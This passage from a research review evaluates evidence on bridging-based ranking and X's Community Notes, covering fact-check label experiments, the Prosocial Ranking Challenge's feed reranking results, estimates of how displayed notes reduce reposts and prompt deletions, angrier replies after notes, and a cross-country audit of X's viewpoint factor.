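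The source of a check may matter more to people who distrust professional fact-checkers. In September 2025, Hegemann showed 1,450 US Republicans a simulated feed (*The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*). In the feed, fictional Republican users posted real statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them false or misleading and five true. Each post had either no label or a label from fact-checkers, other users or AI.

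Participants who used the feed's buttons at least once liked, shared or commented on 57.5% of the false posts without labels. A label from other users reduced this by 2.1 percentage points and an AI label by 2.3. A label from fact-checkers reduced it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The advantage of user labels over fact-checkers' labels was barely significant, and it lost significance when Hegemann included people who never used the buttons or weighted the sample to resemble Republicans nationally. The advantage of AI labels remained significant in both checks.

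Even the most effective of these labels cut engagement by only about 4% in relative terms, far less than the drop of a quarter to a third on Twitter. Hegemann's participants reacted to more than half of the posts, whereas Twitter users retweet well under 1% of what they see, so a reaction in the simulated feed may have meant less. Hegemann also counted comments as engagement, some of which may have criticised the post. Participants were also judging statements by their own party's leader, which people are probably reluctant to disown.

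Results from outside the United States are less encouraging, though they do not test Community Notes itself. In a small German study that Brandtzaeg and colleagues summarise, 123 Facebook users rated an invented "Facebook community" as the least credible source of fact-checks. A preregistered experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested corrections from other users. These slightly reduced belief in misinformation and willingness to share it in Brazil and India, though often not significantly, and had even smaller effects in the United Kingdom. The results may differ from Twitter's surveys because the corrections were short and no algorithm had vetted them, or because the studies took place in different countries.

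Little is known about how long the effects last. Brandtzaeg and colleagues rate the impact of community fact-checking as moderate, and note that many of the studies they reviewed measured only short-term beliefs or engagement. Twitter's surveys, for instance, asked people about the tweet in the same session in which they saw the note.

### Testing the choice of note

Most of these experiments compare showing readers a note with showing them no note or a different kind of fact-check. To test bridging, researchers would need to show some readers of a post the note that bridging selects and others the note that a different rule selects.

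An experiment with AI-written notes comes fairly close. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used a language model to combine the proposed notes on a post into 100 candidate notes. A second model predicted how a random sample of Community Notes raters would judge each candidate, and X's matrix factorisation turned those predictions into a score. The highest-scoring candidate became the "Supernote".

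The researchers then asked 42 Americans, half on the left and half on the right, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts, without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. The comparison somewhat favoured Supernotes, because the researchers included only posts on which their own model scored the Supernote higher. When they ran the participants' ratings through X's algorithm, Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24, both below the 0.40 needed for display. The algorithm's penalties would have lowered these scores, because each note had only about five ratings.

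This first comparison does not separate the effect of better writing from that of better selection. A follow-up with 20 people tested selection alone by comparing each Supernote with a randomly chosen candidate from the same language model. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Even this result does not show that bridging was responsible. Before scoring the candidates, the researchers removed any that were opinionated, too long or had broken links. They also did not compare the bridging score with a plain average of the predicted ratings, which might have picked the same notes if most candidates that pleased one side also pleased the other. The participants judged only how helpful the notes were, not whether they still believed the post. Paid participants may also judge notes differently from contributors on X. *AI Fact-Checking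 in the Wild* (2026) analyses those contributors' ratings of AI-written notes.

A better test would use bridging and a plain average of ratings to select notes from the same set of proposals. It would keep only the posts for which the two methods select different notes, and measure belief and sharing separately for readers of each party. Researchers could do this in a survey with X's public data. On the live site, X would have to display some notes that its algorithm rejects.

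## Randomised tests of bridging in social media feeds

The experiments on notes measured what readers believed and shared, but not whether they came to dislike the other party less. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues ran around the 2024 US presidential election, tested this directly. It compared five alternative rankings of a social media feed with the ordinary one. Only one of the five selected posts by approval from both parties, as predicted by a language model.

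### How the experiment worked

The researchers screened more than 250,000 people, mostly through market research firms, to find 9,386 who would install a browser extension, keep it for at least a week and complete a first survey. Participants used Facebook, Reddit or X, and did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer. Whenever they opened a feed, the extension sent the first posts, usually about 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page displayed them. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back in their original order, so every group had the same delay.

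Participants answered further surveys in the week before the election on 5 November and the week before the inauguration in January. The extension ran for six months, but participants had seen the altered feeds for only about three to four months by the last survey. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, although the researchers had thought they might keep as many as 12,000. Similar proportions dropped out of each group, so the losses probably did not bias the comparison much, but they made the estimates less precise.

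*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered ten primary outcomes before the altered feeds went live, including affective polarisation, empathy, support for partisan violence and time spent on the platforms. The main analysis, also planned in advance, pools all five rankings and compares them with the control group.

### Constructive language or approval from both parties

The Challenge used "bridging" in two senses. Two of its rankings favoured constructive language. The first, "Uprank Bridging", scored posts and comments with classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, that detect reasoning, personal stories, compassion, curiosity, respect and shared interests. The second, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", also subtracted points for language such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. Both rankings moved the average post by about 30% of the list's length,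 or 15 places in a list of 50.

These classifiers use only the text, so a polite, well-reasoned case for banning cars from the town centre would score highly even if every driver rejected it, while a blunt sentence that both camps agreed with might score poorly.

The Diverse Approval ranking, tested with 1,433 people, resembled Polis and Community Notes more closely. It replaced the political posts in a feed with other political posts that both parties were likely to value. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post needed at least 3 from both, and the ranking favoured posts with a higher minimum score, so a post that scored 4 and 4 had an advantage over one that scored 5 and 3. This is the simplest bridging rule, applied to predictions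 instead of votes.

The researchers did not systematically validate those predictions, so their accuracy is unknown. The model may have misrepresented the average Republican or Democrat. The replacement posts also came from a selected pool that included news outlets with little political slant, civil society organisations, state governors and members of Congress. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of cross-party approval from the effect of switching to more official and mainstream sources.

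Diverse Approval also ran for less time before the election than the two language-based rankings. It started on X and Reddit on 5 October and on Facebook on 21 October, while the other two started on 6 September. Until 21 October, a bug stopped it from working for people who visited X through the old twitter.com address.

A finalist design in the competition, from the Indiana University research centre CNetS, used real reactions instead of predictions. It estimated the diversity of a post's audience from the political views of the users who had engaged with it. The design was not among the five rankings tested.

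The other two rankings did not use bridging in either sense. Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democratic politician. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, with the inserted posts making up at most 15% of a person's feed.

### A small reduction in affective polarisation

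The researchers measured affective polarisation with an index that combines the difference between people's feeling thermometer ratings of their own party and the other one with the difference in how comfortable they would be with friends from each party. The table shows the change relative to the control group in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Negative numbers mean less polarisation.

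| Ranking | People | Change in polarisation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | 1,444 | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.057 to +0.017 |
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.052 to +0.022 |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.046 to +0.024 |
| All five together | 6,980 | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |

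(The intervals follow from the published standard errors. The group sizes include some people who did not complete the first survey.)

The pooled result is statistically significant but small. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, shrank by 1.5 degrees, a tenth of the drop from 55 to 40 degrees used earlier to illustrate a success. On its own, the thermometer result is just short of statistical significance, with an interval from a reduction of 3.0 degrees to an increase of 0.1.

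About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and half from feeling warmer towards the opposing one. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. Advocates of bridging want opponents to respect each other more, so a narrower gap is only a partial success if it comes from people liking their own party less.

The pooled result could also be due to chance. Its p-value is about 0.02, so a difference at least this large would appear about one time in fifty if the rankings had no effect. But with ten primary outcomes, one can easily appear significant by chance, and this result would not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. All five estimates are in the same direction, which makes chance a somewhat less likely explanation, but they share a control group and so are not independent.

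Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect, but the experiment was too small to show that it worked less well than the other rankings. Its interval includes a reduction in polarisation slightly larger than the best ranking's estimate, as well as a small increase. If its true effect equalled the pooled average, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the five rankings cannot be statistically distinguished.

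The two rankings with significant effects used a filter for hostile language and a supply of reliable news. The evidence that bridging by approval reduces hostility is therefore weak, even though the paper's abstract attributes the reduction to "bridging content" in general.

### Empathy, violence and trust

The altered feeds had no significant effect on empathy with the other party or on support for partisan violence. The estimated effect on support for violence was a slight increase of 0.020 standard deviations, and its interval was narrow enough to exclude a reduction of more than about 0.015. People can evidently report slightly less dislike of the other party without becoming less willing to excuse threats against its leaders. Well-being and beliefs about the other party's support for violence did not change significantly either, nor did knowledge of the news, even with Add News.

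Trust in other people rose by a statistically significant 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. This is encouraging because the question was about people in general and did not mention parties. But trust was a secondary outcome in the registered plan and one of many outcomes, so this result also needs to be replicated.

### User experience and time spent

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers asked whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News, which lowered it by 0.068, and Challenging Stereotypes, which lowered it by 0.064. Add News was the worst ranking for user experience, although it was among the best for reducing polarisation. Diverse Approval did not significantly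 change the score. Stray and colleagues suggest that scores may have fallen because news can be depressing, because people dislike having their expectations contradicted, or because the new posts displaced ones people valued.

The effect on time spent varied by platform. The table gives changes in minutes per day.

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
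| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Published total for all five | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

The researchers conclude from the increase on X that a platform can reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement, but this does not hold for Diverse Approval, the ranking most like Community Notes. Diverse Approval cut time on X by about half a minute from an average of three, or 17%, and reduced likes, shares and other reactions there by about a quarter. The reason is unclear, since Challenging Stereotypes also replaced political posts with ones from a prepared pool, yet people who saw it spent more time on X.

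The published totals are almost identical to the figures for the two language-based rankings combined, and do not represent an average of all five rankings. For X, a simple average of the five estimates is only +0.13 minutes. The totals may be so close to the figures for the two language-based rankings because the statistical model compares people on the same date who are equally far into the experiment, and the control group's assigned start dates match those of these two rankings, which began first. If so, the other three rankings contribute almost nothing to the totals. The survey results come from a simpler model that does not have this problem.

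### Removing hostile posts from X

A shorter experiment offers clearer evidence that the content of a feed affects how people feel about the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the feeds of 1,256 X users in the summer before the election. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

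A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what participants saw before their feeds changed. After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week with such posts pushed far down the feed, while others saw more of them. Each group had its own control group.

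People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees cooler. Chance or a flaw in the survey would be unlikely to produce effects of similar size in opposite directions. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few were probably giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

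Anger and sadness changed too, but only in short surveys shown in the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions when they asked after the experiment. Changing the feed had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, although the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest drop.

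The ranking in this experiment reduced exposure to hostility, as Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did in the Challenge. It didn't consider which posts both parties liked, so the experiment did not test bridging by approval. In the Challenge, promoting constructive language without demoting hostile language had a smaller estimated effect, though the difference could be due to chance. The two experiments give stronger support for removing hostile posts than for promoting posts with cross-party appeal.

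### How large are these effects?

Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment, but the earlier figure is a change in warmth towards the other party, while theirs is a narrowing of the gap between feelings towards the two parties. If greater warmth towards the other party accounted for about half of that narrowing, as the polarisation index suggests, the comparable figure from the Challenge is only about 0.7 degrees.

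The team also cites a Facebook experiment by Levy (2021), in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side of politics, which it says reduced polarisation by about 1 degree. Earlier experiments with Meta on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation when they switched people to a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources. None of those changes selected posts for being constructive or less hostile, which may explain why they had no effect.

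One-off interventions, such as a short conversation or a quiz, have larger immediate effects. The Challenge team cites a review by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), which found an average reduction of 5.4 degrees. The review also raised serious doubts about whether the effects last and whether the interventions could reach enough people. A platform can apply a new ranking to everyone and leave it running, so a lasting reduction of 1.5 degrees could matter more than a reduction of 5.4 degrees that faded within weeks.

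The case for a lasting effect is reasonable but incomplete. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge announcement calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment ran long enough for much of the novelty to wear off, but the main analysis averages the effect across the pre-election and January surveys, so it cannot show whether the effect grew, held steady or faded between them.

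Stray and colleagues also say that a 1.5-degree change would reverse about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States, where the thermometer gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year. A gap of nearly 39 degrees would remain. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it does not mean that the rankings undid whatever caused the rise.

### Would a whole platform see larger effects?

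The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, partly because the extension could not change feeds on phones. Participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the monitored browser, while about half reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total. The extension therefore probably left most of what they saw unchanged.

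Extending the new ranking to phones would greatly increase exposure to it, but the effect might not grow in proportion. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser, where they averaged 44 minutes a day, and removed over 90% of the hostile posts from one group's feeds. The change was still only about two degrees, although it took just a week.

The second reason is that people influence one another. Less polarised users tend to like and share less polarising material, so changing everyone's feed could also improve what their friends see. This effect seems plausible, but an experiment that changes the feeds of scattered individuals cannot measure it.

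The third and most important reason is the change in writers' incentives that Ovadya hopes for. But some writers might learn to satisfy the formula without becoming more constructive, for instance by putting hostile messages in polite language or avoiding contentious subjects.

Some evidence supports the last concern. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple bridging rule put links from higher-quality websites at the top but could also push down links about controversial topics. Ranking all topics together favours a recipe that both parties enjoy over a fair article on abortion that some readers on each side dislike. Hostility might then fall only because people see less politics, which would partly confirm the objection that bridging suppresses legitimate conflict.

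A platform could avoid some of this by comparing political posts only with other political posts. Diverse Approval did something similar by replacing political posts with other political posts and adding more to feeds where they made up less than 15%. Even then, posts about abortion might rank below posts about less divisive political subjects, such as road repairs.

The results may also not carry over to other platforms. Among Challenge participants who had not used X in the two weeks before the experiment, the estimated reduction in polarisation was 0.015 standard deviations and not significant. This leaves little firm evidence that the rankings work on Facebook or Reddit alone, though it does not prove that they work only on X.

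### Tests by Facebook and X

Platforms have also tried using real approval across groups, though not to measure hostility. *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (Thorburn and Ovadya, Nieman Lab, 2023) cites evidence from internal documents, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen in 2021, that Facebook tested a ranking that favoured comments with positive reactions from diverse audiences. The comments it favoured were better in quality, and users had far less often flagged them as bullying, hateful or an incitement to violence.

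This is useful evidence that approval across groups can identify less abusive comments. The reactions came from real users, which avoids the main weakness of Diverse Approval. But the test covered comments under posts, not the choice of posts in the main feed. This account also includes no figures and no measure of how readers felt about their opponents, whom they could dislike as much as before even if the comments became more pleasant.

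X began a related trial in June 2025. According to Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025), X asked a small number of Community Notes contributors in the United States to rate posts, including ones that nobody had called misleading. X selected the posts using early likes, and contributors could say, for example, whether a post was funny or helped to unify people on a polarising issue. X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm that identifies posts liked by people with different perspectives. The Express Tribune's *X introduces experiment using Community Notes to identify popular posts* quotes a 24 July update in which X described the participants as a small, random group of contributors.

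Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge of the trial, told Axios that the company's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues". He hoped that highlighting this agreement would build momentum behind widely shared opinions, and said the idea had "potential to change the world". The trial itself only collected data. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that highlighting posts was only a future possibility, and reports that the ratings would not affect a post's reach. Such a trial can show which posts people from both sides like, but not how showing everyone more of them would affect hostility.

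A public test may take place on Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose among feeds built by outsiders. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source software for such feeds, which would also work on phones. People who choose a less divisive feed may differ from those who don't, so researchers would still need to assign feeds at random to measure the feeds' effect.

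## What happens to posts after a note appears

Twitter's published test of notes on its live site ended in September 2022. Outside researchers have since used public data to track posts before and after a note appears. X displays notes when contributors approve them, not at random, so the researchers have to estimate what would have happened to each post without its note.

### Estimating spread without a note

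More contributors see a popular post, so its notes are more likely to get enough ratings to be displayed. Simply comparing posts with and without displayed notes therefore makes notes look harmful. In the data from *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), the median post with a displayed note had 432 reposts after 36 hours, compared with 258 for posts whose proposed notes stayed hidden, but the notes probably did not cause this difference.

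Comparing the same post before and after its note tends to overstate the note's effect. Reposting usually slows within hours, so even a note that everyone ignored would appear to reduce it.

One solution is a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts without notes that matches the history of a post with a note. Suppose a post gets 100, 80 and 60 reposts in the three hours before its note appears. No other post has the same record, but two posts without notes come close: A got 120, 100 and 80, and B got 80, 60 and 40, so their average matches exactly. In the next hour, A gets 60 reposts and B gets 20, an average of 40. If the post with the note gets 22, the estimated effect of the note is a 45% reduction in reposts that hour.

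Difference-in-differences instead compares how two groups change. Suppose posts with notes averaged 100 reposts an hour before the notes appeared and 30 afterwards, while similar posts without notes fell by a quarter at the same age, from 80 to 60. If the posts with notes would also have fallen by a quarter without them, they would have averaged 75 reposts an hour. They averaged 30, so the notes reduced reposts by 60%.

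With both methods, the estimated effect of a note can include the effect of something else that happened at the same time. For example, a news report exposing a rumour might persuade contributors to approve a note and readers to stop sharing the post. A close match before the note appears makes the estimate more credible, but it cannot rule this out.

### Large drops in reposts and smaller drops in views

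Slaughter and colleagues used synthetic controls to study 6,757 posts that received notes between 16 March and 23 June 2023. They built the controls from 33,321 posts with proposed notes that X had not displayed.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

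Views fell least, probably because people choose what to repost but have less control over what appears in their feeds. People who still see the post now see the correction too, so the smaller drop in views is not necessarily a failure.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used difference-in-differences on a larger sample. They collected 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024 and matched those with displayed notes to similar posts without them, using characteristics such as the author's follower count and topic. Over the twelve hours after a note appeared, reposts were 61.2% lower than expected. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth.

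The researchers found no extra drop in a placebo group. Their estimate also remained stable when they allowed the two groups' trends to diverge twice as much after a note appeared as before. A news report published at the same time could still explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it.

The reduction was almost identical among left-leaning reposters (62.5%) and right-leaning ones (62.6%), as one would hope for notes that both sides had approved. It was larger among people who had never interacted with the author (68.2%) than among those who had (58.6%). Notes also had less effect on posts about politics or health and on posts from accounts with many followers. Notes may therefore be least effective at stopping a prominent politician's loyal followers from spreading a false claim.

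X's published ranking code does not penalise posts with notes, so Chuai and colleagues attribute the reduction to readers' behaviour. The ranking may still contribute indirectly, because a feed that favours predicted engagement will probably show a post to fewer people if fewer people like it.

Like Twitter's live test, these studies do not compare bridging with other ways of selecting notes.

### Why the estimates differ

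Much of the gap between 46.1% and 61.2% comes from the different periods studied. In the 2024 version of their study, Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced later reposts by about 25% in each of the programme's first two months and by 70.5% after 21 months. Faster notes may explain some of this growth. Their monthly estimates for March to June 2023, which includes the whole of Slaughter and colleagues' sample, range from 45.6% to 55.2%. The two methods therefore give similar results for roughly the same months.

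Twitter's randomised test found a smaller reduction of 25–34%, but it measured the reduction per view. The later studies measured total reposts, which also fall when fewer people see a post. The reductions of 46.1% in reposts and 13.5% in views imply a drop of about 38% in reposts per view, which is closer to the test's result.

### How late notes reduce the total effect

A note cannot prevent reposts made before it appears. In the 2026 study, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts with notes took an average of only 6.25 hours to receive half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours.

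The table illustrates the consequences for a post that would get 1,000 reposts without a note. For simplicity, it assumes that the number of reposts still to come halves every 6.25 hours and that a note prevents 61.2% of them.

| Note appears after | Reposts already made | Reposts prevented | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 199 | 490 | 49% |
| 6.25 hours | 500 | 306 | 31% |
| 12.5 hours | 750 | 153 | 15% |
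| 18.1 hours | 866 | 82 | 8% |

Using the posts' actual histories, Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes would have reduced total reposts by 52.3% if they had all appeared after two hours, but that the reduction would not have been statistically significant if they had all appeared after more than 24 hours. With the notes' real timing, the estimated reduction was 14.9% on average, with a median of 10.1%. Both figures are close to the 11.6% reduction that Slaughter and colleagues found over posts' whole lives.

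Late notes also seem to have less effect on the reposts still to come. In the 2024 version, notes that appeared after 4 to 8 hours reduced later reposts by 68.0%, while those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours reduced them by 46.1%.

The 14.9% figure weights every post equally, regardless of how often it was reposted. Notes reduced the average number of reposts per post from a predicted 2,222 to 1,792, a drop of about 19% in total reposts. Notes therefore seem to have prevented a larger share of reposts on the most widely shared posts.

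Even 19% overstates the effect on misleading posts as a whole, because it covers only posts with displayed notes, and most proposed notes are never displayed. The 61.2% estimate uses only about 20,450 of the 36,082 posts with displayed notes, presumably because the notes on the rest appeared too late to leave twelve hours of data.

### Authors who delete their posts

Some authors delete a post after a note appears on it. To estimate how often the note is the reason, researchers use a regression discontinuity design, comparing posts whose notes scored just above and just below the 0.40 needed for display. A note that scores 0.41 is hardly better than one that scores 0.38, but readers see only the one at 0.41. If deletions jump at the threshold, display is probably the cause.

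Chuai and colleagues found that displaying a note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* describes this as a 94.3% increase in the likelihood of deletion, but the odds are the chance that a post is deleted divided by the chance that it isn't. In the 2024 data, users deleted 9.8% of posts without displayed notes. From that starting rate, 94.3% higher odds would raise the share deleted to about 17.4%, an increase of roughly 78%. Notes would then cause one extra deletion for every 13 posts that display them.

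Suspensions by X did not increase at the threshold, which suggests that notes affected authors' decisions and did not trigger enforcement by the platform.

*Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?* (Gao, Zhang and Rui, 2026) used the same design and found a smaller effect. According to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, the study analysed 264,600 posts from June to August 2024 and January to February 2025. Users were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public, and the effect appeared in both periods. Among deleted posts, those whose notes appeared sooner were also deleted sooner.

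The two studies observed deletions differently, which may explain some of the gap between 32% and 78%. Gao and colleagues compared X's public data from one day to the next to see which posts in their 2024 sample had been deleted, as Levitt (2024) explains in the University of Illinois article *Study*. Chuai and colleagues checked in 2024 whether posts from as far back as October 2022 were still available, so they could count much later deletions. The studies also cover different periods. Both estimates apply to notes near the threshold, and post authors may respond differently to notes with much higher scores.

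Gao, Zhang and Rui attribute most of the effect to post authors' concern for their reputation and the social pressure they perceive. In an earlier version of the study, authors' decisions depended far more on how many people had interacted with the post than on how many followers they had. This fits the explanation but is indirect evidence of motive. Some authors may have deleted a post because the note convinced them that they were wrong.

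### What authors post next

According to the argument from rewards, writers will behave differently when a platform changes what it rewards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) tested this to a limited extent in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. They followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, and used posts with hidden notes for comparison.

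After an account's first displayed note, its number of original posts changed by −0.1%, with an interval from −2.7% to +2.6%. The number of posts that a GPT model classified as misleading rose by 3.8%, which was not statistically significant. These measurements cover only the four days before and the four days after the note.

The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts published 10.2% more posts after their first note. The number of misleading posts they published over four weeks also rose by an estimated 8.3%, though this was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. The proportion of their posts that were misleading did not change detectably, so any increase in misleading posts seems to reflect more posting overall.

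Studies differ on how much authors post after receiving a note. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Affect Audience and Author Responses?*, found that authors posted less but that the quality of their posts did not improve. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) also cites evidence of less frequent posting. Zhou and colleagues studied a longer period than Chuai and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference. Chuai and colleagues also counted only original posts and could not include accounts that had since disappeared.

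Authors appear to lose some attention after a note appears on their posts. Zhou and colleagues found lower engagement with authors who had received notes, and Chuai and colleagues found fewer reposts and replies per post in the following week. However, the review cites evidence that authors with small followings often gain followers after a note. The overall penalty may be too small to change how people post.

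This is only weak evidence against Ovadya's argument. A note penalises a misleading claim, but a feed ranked by bridging would also penalise accurate posts that one side disliked, so it would change the rewards for far more of what people write.

### Angrier replies

Replies to a post become angrier after a note appears, although advocates of bridging hope to make conflict less hostile. In *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024) collected 2,225,260 direct replies to 1,841 English-language posts from December 2022 to April 2023 that had displayed notes.

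Language models scored the emotions in each reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers multiplied the scores for anger and disgust to measure moral outrage. They then tested for a sudden change when the note appeared, using replies from the 16 hours before and after.

| | Before the note | After the note | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 0.521 | 0.559 | +7.3% |
| Anger | 0.154 | 0.174 | +13.2% |
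| Disgust | 0.090 | 0.094 | +4.7% |
| Moral outrage | 0.019 | 0.023 | +16.0% |

(The percentages come from unrounded scores.)

The changes are small in absolute terms. Anger, for instance, rose by the equivalent of two points on a 100-point scale. Total anger may even fall, because notes also reduce the number of replies. If the 21.9% reduction that Slaughter and colleagues found applied to these posts, total anger across all replies would be about 12% lower than without notes, although the average reply would be angrier.

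Chuai and colleagues interpret the outrage as a response to misinformation. Readers learn that a post is misleading and tell the author so, which may encourage the author to delete it and others to be more careful. The anger would then help enforce a standard of honesty that both parties share.

People don't seem to be angry at the notes. Only 0.6% of replies posted after a note appears mention it, and those replies contain less outrage than the rest. Two of the researchers read the most outraged reply to each of 100 posts and judged that every one targeted the post or its author. In their separate study of note stability, Chuai and colleagues found that contributors also rated a note more favourably after it appeared.

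But these checks cannot separate anger at a falsehood from hostility towards the other party, because both would be aimed at the post's author. Someone who already despised a senator could use the note to attack them. The wording of the replies offers some support for the hostility explanation. Replies containing "wrong", "fake" or "false" expressed less outrage on average than those containing "racist", "dumb" or "corrupt", so the most outraged replies seem more likely to attack the person than the claim.

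The mix of people replying may also change. A note could attract the author's critics or discourage supporters from replying, which would make the average reply angrier even if nobody's feelings changed. Critics who discover a post might also rate its note and leave angry replies at about the same time. The results held when the researchers looked only at the two hours before and after the note appeared, so gradual changes are an unlikely explanation, but a sudden influx of critics remains possible.

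There is little evidence so far that outrage improves authors' behaviour. In their study of authors' later posts, Chuai and colleagues found no significant difference between authors whose posts drew more outraged replies after the note and those whose posts did not. Outrage might still lead some authors to delete the post, but the researchers who studied replies could not test this because they could not collect deleted posts.

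Anger and outrage rose on both political and non-political posts, so party hostility is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It may still explain much of the increase on political posts, which were the only ones where disgust rose significantly. Comparing replies from the poster's own party with replies from the other party would help settle this. If outrage rose equally in both groups, anger at the falsehood would be the better explanation. Researchers would also need to survey people who read the post without replying, since a note could provoke a few angry replies without changing how most readers feel about the other party.

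## Audits of which notes are shown, how fast and how accurate

A displayed note slows the spread of a post, but most misleading posts never get one. X chooses notes by looking for approval from raters at both ends of its viewpoint factor, which helps only if that factor matches real political divisions. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) tested whether it matches them in 13 countries, using all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had published by March 2025.

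### Does the viewpoint factor match real politics?

X does not reveal which account gave each rating, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not look up the raters' politics. They looked at the politics of the people who wrote the posts instead. Raters tend to approve of notes that correct their opponents, so if the viewpoint factor captures politics, notes under left-wing and right-wing posts should fall on opposite sides of zero.

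The researchers estimated authors' politics from which members of parliament each account followed. A statistical method placed accounts close together if they followed the same politicians, and the researchers took the direction along which accounts differed most to represent the country's main political division. They then used an expert survey of parties to position accounts on two scales, left–right and hostility to elites and institutions.

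The table shows how well each scale predicted the sign of the viewpoint factor in eight of the countries. The score is the chance that the scale correctly orders two accounts, one whose notes mostly have positive factors and one whose notes mostly have negative factors. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect match 1.

| | Main division | Left–right | Anti-elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
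| Germany | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| United Kingdom | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

The main division scored about 0.81 on average across the 13 countries, and no country scored below 0.73. This is good evidence that raters at opposite ends of the factor disagree about politics. The match is even closer for posts by politicians. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had negative factors, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democrats had positive ones.

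In Argentina, the factor follows attitudes to elites much more closely than it follows the left-right divide, so it does not always mean left against right. The three American scores are identical, presumably because any scale that separates only two parties puts accounts in much the same order.

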